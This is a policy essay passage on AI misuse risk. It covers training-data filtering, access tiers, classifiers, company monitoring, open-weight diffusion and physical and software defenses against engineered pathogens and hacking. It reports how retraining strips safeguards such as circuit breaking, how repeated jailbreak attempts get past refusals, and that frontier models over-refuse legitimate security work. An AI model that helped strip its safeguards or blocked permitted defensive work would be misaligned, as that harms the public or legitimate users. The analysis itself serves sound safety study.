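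The researchers tested the models on related but harmless facts to avoid handling real weapons information. They used an existing set of multiple-choice questions, but repaired it first because a model could score 46 per cent just by picking the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder format that does not show the choices side by side. The researchers saw no decline in the models' other abilities.

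The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the safeguard still worked. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company could remove such a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own business.

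However, when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right documents could read them without an AI. This argument works well for experts but less well for novices, who may find a paper and need a model to explain it.

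They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The retraining took less than a day on two high-end chips. They expect the main cost to be collecting good material to teach the model. The papers and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to get. These obstacles would stop many individuals, but not a state or a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo.

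The result may not carry over to frontier models. The test models were small and deliberately undertrained, and a much better model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the method works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking probably falls in between, since much of it is ordinary programming skill that no developer would want to remove.

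Some leading developers have said they filter their training data too, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had published exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### One model, several levels of access

Many people have good reasons to ask dangerous questions. A hospital's security staff need to know how an attacker would break in, and vaccine researchers need to know what makes a virus spread. Developers increasingly handle such questions by checking who is asking.

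Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has the full set. Mythos 5.1 has fewer, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards for approved life scientists and, when it released the model in September 2026, planned to relax the cyber safeguards for approved security workers. Approval for biology work therefore doesn't automatically relax the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's business customers can also use a product that runs on Mythos 5.1 to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, without direct access to the model.

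OpenAI has a similar system called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, both of which require identity checks, monitoring and signed legal statements. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers from general models for people doing defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research.

OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced hacking requests. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the classifiers on and 2 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the special model in the Red tier, completed 95 per cent. Removing the classifiers barely changed the general model's completion rate because its training still led it to refuse.

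For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began with a much smaller group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a few testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

Vetting keeps out strangers, but it is weak against insiders. A scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, like the FBI's suspect, would be an ideal candidate for an approved biology account. Attackers can also steal accounts, which is presumably why OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that developers have mostly evaluated the versions they release to the public and have given less consistent attention to those in trusted access programs.

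### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

A request rarely reveals what the user intends, so developers look for features more common in attackers' requests. Fable 5.1 will search for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders normally have their own source code, and attackers often don't. The rule is sensible, but it blocks an honest researcher examining somebody else's product and lets through an attacker studying open-source software.

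Biology offers fewer clues of this kind. Anthropic tested an earlier version, Mythos 5, on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model did better than software built specifically for protein work. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model rather than trying to separate good uses from bad. Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards.

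These broad rules also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models were often refusing requests from many security workers. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some security workers may switch to models with weaker safeguards or none.

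Still, a false alarm here does far less harm than one in the high-tech panopticon. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Suppose the figure was 4 per cent and one session in a million was dangerous. Even if the classifiers caught every dangerous session, they would have raised about 40,000 false alarms for each one. But each of those 40,000 users only received an answer from a slightly older model, and Anthropic told them so. Developers can therefore tolerate error rates that would be unacceptable in policing.

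### The weakest capable model

So far, all this protects only people who go through the developer. Publishing a model's parameters changes what each safeguard can do.

| Safeguard | Where it works | Once the parameters are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | In the model | Further training can undo it |
| Classifiers | On the developer's servers | Users can leave them out |
| Filtered training data | In the model | Users must find the missing material and supply it |
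| Access tiers | In the developer's accounts | Nobody has to open an account |

Suppose that 95 per cent of AI use goes through models with perfect safeguards. The other 5 per cent goes through an open-weight model that has no safeguards and is four months behind the protected models. That lag is close to the estimate in a September 2026 Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. An attacker can wait four months and use the open-weight model. Raising the protected share from 95 to 99 per cent would not lengthen the wait.

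The delay reduces the danger more when the danger is growing faster. If the expected rate of catastrophes doubles every year, a four-month delay keeps it about 21 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. If it doubles every four months, the delay halves it. Once the danger stops growing, the delay no longer reduces it. These reductions are far smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold reductions that a very dangerous world would need, so the main benefit of the delay is the time it gives others to prepare.

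Safeguards do more against people who use whatever model they already have than against people who look for an unprotected one. If four in five would-be attackers never look, safeguards could deny them AI help. Those who do look are probably the most patient and competent.

Barnett and Scher expect that, without much stronger government intervention, developers will openly release highly capable models and greatly increase the danger from malicious users. This forecast is reasonable given the record up to mid-2026, but the leading Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the parameters. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and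 warned organizations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model in August.

These steps matter because, on Raschka's figures for early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. If the Chinese companies had kept their models private, an attacker might have had to wait that much longer. Reducing a model's abilities before publication could help more than a delay, but only if the reduction lasts. Other people may be able to reverse it if the developers used extra training at the end rather than filtering the data at the start.

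Models other than large chatbots also matter. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete viruses, 16 of which infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. Such viruses don't infect people. But the article notes that a fairly small model trained on good biological data can do this kind of design work, so a rule limited to the largest models would not cover it.

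Refusal is harder to build into a genome model because it works with genetic sequences and doesn't hold a conversation. Developers can still filter its training data, as Evo 2's developers did by leaving out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

### What laws require of developers

Most safeguards are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and find that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn these practices into law.

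The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce biological risks. The Act excuses publishers of open-weight models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. A voluntary code explains how to comply, but GovAI finds that developers have wide discretion over how they test for biological risks and what they report. Regulators therefore struggle to compare companies' results or to judge whether safeguards still work after release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law bans open-weight models as such.

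China may restrict them more directly. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Anyone in the world can download a published model, so the rule might in practice stop Chinese companies from publishing their best ones, though it would do nothing about attackers inside China.

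Any such rule has to apply before publication, because developers lose control of a model once its parameters are out (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company that runs its own model can repair a flawed safeguard after release, but the publisher of an open-weight model gets only one attempt. A law could therefore require the publisher to let independent testers retrain the model first and see whether dangerous abilities return. Even if none did, the test would show only that those testers could not restore them with the time and money they had.

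Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that safety rules could also serve the business interests of the companies asking for them. He thinks many of their fears are sincere. But OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums while cheap open-weight models threaten their sales, so they would gain a lot from a rule that kept those models off the market. That is a reason for governments to base the rules on tests by people with nothing to gain from the result, though it doesn't make the danger any less real.

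### Monitoring by the companies

Like a sniffer dog, a safeguard that judged each request separately and kept no record of it would involve very little surveillance, but developers have found that such a safeguard isn't enough.

One reason is that users can try again. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get around its safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The company can stop this person only by noticing the failed attempts, so it has to keep a record of them. A dangerous project may also consist of many requests that look innocent one at a time, so OpenAI has improved its safeguards' ability to connect separate conversations. It also applies wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk.

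Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promises not to train new models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and then to delete it in almost all cases. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, for example to run code or browse the web. This monitoring is meant to catch the AI doing something unauthorized, but the software has to read what the AI does for its users.

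Companies can pass on what they find. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers might refer a user to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A government can also demand records by court order. Safeguards therefore still involve surveillance, but they move part of it from the state to a few companies, which decide what looks suspicious.

The scope of this monitoring is still much smaller than in Bostrom's panopticon. At least 700 million people, about 8 per cent of the world's population, used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If each of them used these systems for half an hour a day, AI companies could observe only that use, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the hours that freedom tags would record.

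Hours are an imperfect measure because people tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, which a camera might never capture. The share will also grow as AI agents take over more of people's work and correspondence.

Users can refuse this monitoring by not using the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule. A citizen forced to wear a camera around his neck would have no such choice. The freedom to go elsewhere makes this monitoring tolerable, but attackers have it too, which limits what the monitoring can achieve.

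This kind of monitoring passes the surveillance test as long as it covers a particular service that people can do without. It would come close to failing if AI became as necessary as a telephone and governments required every provider to identify its users, keep their conversations and share them.

Governments might be tempted to go further because no provider can check which open-weight models people run on their home computers. To make sure nobody was running an unprotected one, they would have to inspect private computers everywhere, which is the kind of surveillance that safeguards were supposed to make unnecessary.

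## Strengthening defenses before a capability spreads

Once an attacker can run a capable model without safeguards, safety depends on how much damage the attacker can still do. Better defenses lower the success rate *s* for all attackers, including those who use no AI, and nobody has to monitor the attackers or police their governments. Strengthening defenses is the most popular proposal for escaping the dilemma, but its supporters disagree about whether it can work alone.

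### Four versions of the idea

Differential technological development means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom argues that this is worthwhile even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, because protection would ideally arrive before the danger, or else soon after it. The policy works only if people can guess which inventions will be dangerous. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball's color represents how harmful the invention is, so he gives each ball a texture that hints at its color. He also ties some balls together, because one invention can lead to others. Cheap DNA synthesis, for example, speeds up work on both vaccines and pathogens. He would speed up outbreak monitoring but be more cautious about advancing DNA synthesis machines.

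Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants inventors and funders to favor technologies that make defense easier, partly because people who can defend themselves don't need a powerful protector who might turn on them. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its decentralised government survive.

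Buterin doubts that this is enough if AI advances very fast. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested an emergency "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. AI chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none. These bodies would come close to being the world authority he hopes to avoid, although they couldn't favor one country's chips.

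In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assume that a capability will spread and ask how to reduce the harm. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In an attack on a power grid, the threat of prison might deter the attacker, separate control networks might block the attack, and spare transformers would shorten the blackout. Bernardi and colleagues see such adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, which get harder to enforce as more developers catch up.

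The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the most critical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments can't enforce nonproliferation once many people can train capable models, and that trying to do so makes society more fragile, because a failure at one of the few companies allowed to offer advanced AI can affect everybody. They prefer defenses at the points where attacks arrive, such as email filters, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

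All of these authors want stronger defenses, but they disagree about whether to delay dangerous models as well. Bostrom would delay them, Buterin would in an emergency, and Narayanan and Kapoor generally wouldn't. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly people can build defenses. Programmers can start using a new model for defense within days, so the case against restrictions is fairly strong in computer security. In biology, much of the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on doesn't exist yet.

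### Four defenses against a new pathogen

Doctors usually notice a new disease only after several patients have unusual symptoms. Sewage can reveal it sooner. Most sewage monitoring checks for particular known viruses and would probably miss an engineered one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage, and software looks for sequences that are spreading quickly or seem artificial.

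Suppose a disease is spreading in a city of one million and cases double every three days. If monitoring can detect the disease once 1 per cent of residents have caught it, detection takes about 40 days from the first case. Monitoring that is ten times as sensitive takes about 30 days, but a ten-day wait for laboratory results would cancel the gain.

By the mid-2020s, the main American program sampled sewage at more than 1,000 sites serving over 100 million people, mostly to track known diseases. SecureBio's network for untargeted sequencing had only a few dozen sites. At an assumed $500,000 per site each year, sequencing at 1,000 sites worldwide would cost $500 million a year and would probably take about two years to set up. Sewage mixes traces of thousands of people, so this monitoring passes the surveillance test.

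Respirators that fit well can start protecting people on the first day. A reusable one with replaceable filters costs about $30. Buying one for a tenth of the world's population, to keep food, water, power and hospitals running, would cost about $25 billion, or 0.02 per cent of one year's world output. Factories making 100 million a month would take just over eight months to produce them. 3M reached roughly that rate for disposable respirators in 2020, but reusable ones are a much smaller business, so even a year is optimistic. Several governments have stocks of disposable masks, but none seems to have bought reusable respirators for all its essential workers.

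Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill germs in the air. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) reports that these lamps reduced the level of live airborne bacteria by as much as 98 per cent.

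The concentration of germs in a room is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the air in it. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, and a lamp has the same effect as replacing it another 18 times, the concentration falls by 90 per cent. But people also catch diseases at home and in close conversation. If half of all infections happen in rooms with lamps, the lamps prevent at most about 45 per cent of infections. That reduction would stop a disease in which each case infects 1.5 others, but not one in which each case infects three.

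American commercial buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor space. One $500 lamp for every 30 square metres would cost about $150 billion before installation. Equipping only the most crowded tenth would take 30 million lamps and cost $15 billion. An industry making ten million lamps a year would need three years to supply them, and in 2026 these lamps were still a niche product. In an emergency, people could tape furnace filters to a household fan in under an hour for less than $100.

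Vaccines come last because developers need to know which pathogen they are targeting. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days from the publication of the genome. CEPI plans to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses beforehand and have factories ready to adapt them. It sought $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026. Progress has been uneven, and in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

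Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late unless other measures slowed the outbreak first. If scientists identified the disease after 1,000 cases and cases kept doubling every three days, it would reach everyone in the world within about 70 days. If respirators and clean air lengthened the doubling time to ten days, there would be about a million cases when the first doses were ready.

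### Giving defenders the new model first

In computer security, AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use new models first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and health care.

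Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

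| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Still without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, new reports outnumbered new patches by more than six to one. At that rate of patching, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic can miss patches and sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. But outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and 94 per cent of the ones they reviewed were real.

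Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Publishing those details would help attackers until users have installed the fixes. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody changed it but doesn't let them judge the unpublished findings now.

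OpenAI's Daybreak program puts more emphasis on repair. *Daybreak* (2026) lists about 30 security and consulting firms, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM, that can build OpenAI's models into their services. OpenAI also arranged access for Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. By June, its code-scanning tool had covered more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged another 500,000 fixed. These numbers may include many minor flaws, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's, but they suggest that repair goes faster when companies fix their own code. For open-source projects, OpenAI pays experts to check reports and prepare patches before they reach the maintainers. A first five-day effort produced dozens of accepted patches.

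In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two linked flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and that Google had fixed one of them. OpenAI said the model had also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. OpenAI was still working with others to repair the operating system flaws.

Mythos Preview's head start was short. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, and expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July, 111 days after Glasswing began. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, in one of ten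 attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in three. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws, so whether it counts as comparable depends on the task. Even so, some of Mythos Preview's ability had become public in about four months, before maintainers had repaired most of the flaws Anthropic reported.

By then, frontier models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network that is much better defended and has no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15 hours and cost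 $168.

The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its setup let the models reach internal services directly. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the newest models could break into some British organizations by themselves. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports the NCSC's estimate that open-weight models will have this ability during 2027, roughly 4 to 16 months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

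### Software that doesn't need patches, and software that can't get them

Programmers can prevent some flaws instead of repairing them. Many serious flaws involve programs reading or writing the wrong part of a computer's memory, and memory-safe programming languages largely prevent these errors. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

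Formal verification goes further. Engineers write an exact description of what a program should do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, proving the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel correct would take about 92,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, but somebody still has to write the right description, and the proof assumes that the hardware works. For now, proof suits small, critical components, such as the one that keeps a power station's controls separate from its office network.

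Some old equipment can't be patched. The NCSC advises owners to replace or disconnect exposed systems they can neither patch nor monitor. Equipment that must stay online should be patched within hours.

Disconnecting systems is practical where people can take over. In December 2015, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Keeping manual switches is a cheap way to preserve this option, which a utility loses if it replaces them with software.

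### Which defenses would be ready in time

The table assumes that defensive work starts now and that the diffusion lag is four months. Defenders therefore have four months if a model has just gained the dangerous capability, and 28 months if the capability is still two years away.

| Defense | Months to deploy widely | In time if the capability is new today? | In time if it is two years away? |
|---|---|---|---|
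| Fixing flaws in a well-staffed browser project | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnecting old systems that people can run by hand | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Respirators for a tenth of the world | 12 | No | Yes |
| Getting slow organizations to install patches | 12 | No | Yes |
| Untargeted sewage sequencing at 1,000 sites | 24 | No | Yes |
| Cleaner air in the most crowded buildings | 36 | No | No |
| Fixing the open-source backlog of November 2026 | 45 | No | No |
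| Prototype vaccines and factories on standby | 60 | No | No |
| Moving core software to safer languages | 72 | No | No |
| Replacing old industrial systems | 120 | No | No |

Most of these times are rough guesses. The backlog estimate uses the repair rate measured between May and November, and better AI tools could shorten it a great deal. The broad result still holds if the guesses are off by a few months. If the lag were 12 months instead of four, only respirators and faster patching would change from late to on time in the first case.

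Starting early helps more than a longer lag. A defender who waits a year to start preparing for a capability that is two years away has only 16 months left before it spreads, so sewage sequencing would also be late.

Dangerous hacking ability already exists, so the "new today" column applies to the software defenses, and most of them are late. It is uncertain when AI could give many people the means to cause a pandemic. If it already can, none of the biological defenses would be ready. If that is two years away, respirators and monitoring could be ready, and governments could afford both.

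### Objections and replies

Research on defense can help attackers. A list of 400 unrepaired software flaws is valuable to a thief, and so is a model with fewer safeguards. Laboratory work on vaccines may show which changes make a virus worse. Physical defenses are the safest to promote, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from a warehouse of respirators or a filter in a school. Software developers can limit who sees a finding until the fix is out, but the long backlog leaves more time for it to leak.

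Defenses also tend to reach rich countries first. The eleven launch partners in Project Glasswing were nearly all American, and the governments OpenAI named in June are all wealthy. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received a COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. A pathogen released in an unprotected country could spread to other countries.

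Price alone doesn't have to cause this gap. Respirators for a tenth of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries would cost about $2 billion, and rich countries would have a selfish reason to pay. Fixes to Firefox and Linux are free to everyone, though a clinic with old computers may never install them. OpenAI has also pledged $1 billion for the frontline defenders who most need help, but money can't quickly replace equipment that a factory or hospital uses every day.

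In his comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Herd makes the deeper objection that defenses would gain only months or years before AI far exceeded human ability. He concludes that nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover is probably the only strategy that works in the long run, though he agrees that defense could be crucial until then.

One reply is that defenders would also have superhuman AI. This is persuasive in computer security, where AI could rewrite weak software, provided the defenders' AI is reliable and they can install the new code in time. It's less persuasive in biology. A good filter stops airborne germs no matter who designed them, but a much better designer could make a germ that spreads another way. Defenders would then need a new physical product for billions of people, and superhuman AI may not speed up manufacturing and delivery as much as design.

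## Combining partial measures and accepting the risk that remains

Respirators, DNA screening and safeguards in AI models each stop some attacks and miss others. A critic can therefore call the dilemma a false choice. Surveillance, policing and risk all come in degrees, so a society could inspect laboratories but not homes, join treaties without creating a world state, and accept the remaining danger. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the combined measures reduce the danger and how much danger people should accept.

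### A world authority as a danger in itself

Maxwell Tabarrok, who doubts that technology often shifts the balance between attack and defense, argued in 2022 against relying on a single antidote, because he thinks most dangerous technologies have several possible ones. Close supervision of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic changes that strengthen the immune system. The antidote also has to be cheap enough relative to the attack. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect each person, he suggests, defenders might need a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. Nobody knows in advance which inventions will be antidotes, so he wants faster research in many fields.

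One reader replied that inventing an antidote doesn't put it into use. Reusable respirators exist, for example, but governments haven't yet stockpiled them widely. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defense may have to work everywhere, all the time.

Tabarrok's argument against a world authority is more convincing. A government responsible for preventing every catastrophe must first stay in power. It would therefore have reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and develop dangerous weapons for its own use. If 15 per cent of humanity resisted and the government killed them, it would have devastated civilization by Bostrom's standard. A government may also not want to solve a problem that it can solve. Many states subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they could stop.

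Several readers objected that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's claim. Bostrom never concludes that surveillance of everyone would be right on balance, and he calls it unacceptable for even one state to lack strict controls only if a single attack could kill billions. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but he pointed to the paper's summary, where Bostrom writes that a general ability to handle such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The readers are right about the paper as a whole, though it is easy to read the summary as Tabarrok did.

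Their remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. Bostrom's category of easy mass destruction includes only technologies that devastate civilization by default, so it excludes a pathogen that ordinary masks could contain. Since nobody can sort future dangers this way beforehand, it is more useful to ask how much protection a mix of ordinary measures would give.

### How much several barriers stop together

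Suppose an attacker has to get past an AI model's safeguards, a DNA supplier's screening and the defenses that contain an outbreak. If each barrier stops 80 per cent of the attempts that reach it, and the three fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of attempts get through. Three mediocre barriers would do slightly better than a single one that stopped 99 per cent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of attempts bypass all three barriers for a common reason. The share that gets through becomes

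0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8 per cent

That is seven times as many, and the common weakness accounts for almost nine in ten of the successes.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators working. The spare generators could not protect the plant because most of them depended on equipment that the same wave flooded.

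A trusted insider could get past several safeguards at once. Someone in the position of the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks could today apply for an approved biology account with an AI company, order DNA as a legitimate customer and work in a licensed laboratory. Each check would rely on the same good reputation. A state weapons program could pass them just as easily. An air filter works equally well whoever released the pathogen, so it would add more protection than another background check.

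The arithmetic is a reason to look for shared weaknesses before adding more barriers. In the example, a fourth barrier that stopped 80 per cent would lower the share that gets through from 5.8 to 5.2 per cent, while halving the shared weakness would lower it to 3.3 per cent.

Multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier also works only for attacks that have to cross all of them. If one attack in ten needed neither AI nor synthetic DNA, it would face only the last barrier, and 2.7 per cent of all attacks would succeed even if the barriers shared no weakness.

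Attackers can also try repeatedly. An attacker with a 0.8 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. At least one barrier therefore has to lead investigators to the attacker, as when a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order.

### Several authorities instead of one

Dividing power can protect people from tyranny in the same way. Suppose separate bodies control DNA synthesis, advanced chips and high-risk laboratories. If each has a 20 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands within a century, and these risks are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.8 per cent. If a single body held all three powers, that chance would be 20 per cent.

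But attackers benefit from the division because they can look for the most careless authority. Suppose 20 countries license DNA suppliers and each has a 5 per cent chance of enforcing its rules badly at any given time. The chance that at least one is doing so is 64 per cent.

Overlapping authorities can reduce this problem. If the seller's country and the buyer's country both had to approve a shipment of DNA, a careless seller alone could not let a dangerous order through. But honest scientists would have more orders refused. If each country wrongly refused 2 per cent of legitimate orders, about 4 per cent would fail. Both countries might also use the same screening software and so miss the same dangerous orders, or give in to pressure from the same powerful ally.

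### When a mix is enough

The table shows the yearly chance of at least one successful attack after the three barriers have done their work.

| Attacks a year that would succeed without barriers | Barriers fail independently | 5 per cent of attempts bypass all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 44% |

Independent barriers keep the risk at or below 0.1 per cent a year if attacks that would otherwise succeed come no more than once every eight years. With the common weakness, that limit falls to once every 58 years.

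At ten such attacks a year, the barriers would have to stop all but one in 10,000. If each success could kill billions, this is close to the "virtually perfect reliability" that Bostrom demands, and no realistic mix of measures would achieve it. His demand therefore still applies when even one success is intolerable and many people are able and willing to try.

Less destructive weapons leave more room for error, though still a limited amount. If 1,000 people a year tried to destroy a city of a million, a mix of barriers with the common weakness would let about 58 of them succeed. Those attacks would kill around 58 million people a year and reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity in about 21 years. Without them, it would take little more than one year, so the barriers would give people about two more decades to find something better.

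Bostrom suggests that anyone trying to protect civilization might sensibly start with partial measures, such as tracking important laboratory equipment, improving systems for whistleblowers, and asking research funders to consider whether a finding would make bioterrorism easier. He disagrees with Tabarrok about whether to stop there.

### Forecasts for safeguards combined with DNA screening

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked experts what one such mix would achieve in biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Nearly four in five of the specialists had a doctorate, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028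 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how particular AI abilities and protective measures would change that chance.

The median expert estimate rose from a baseline of 0.3 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

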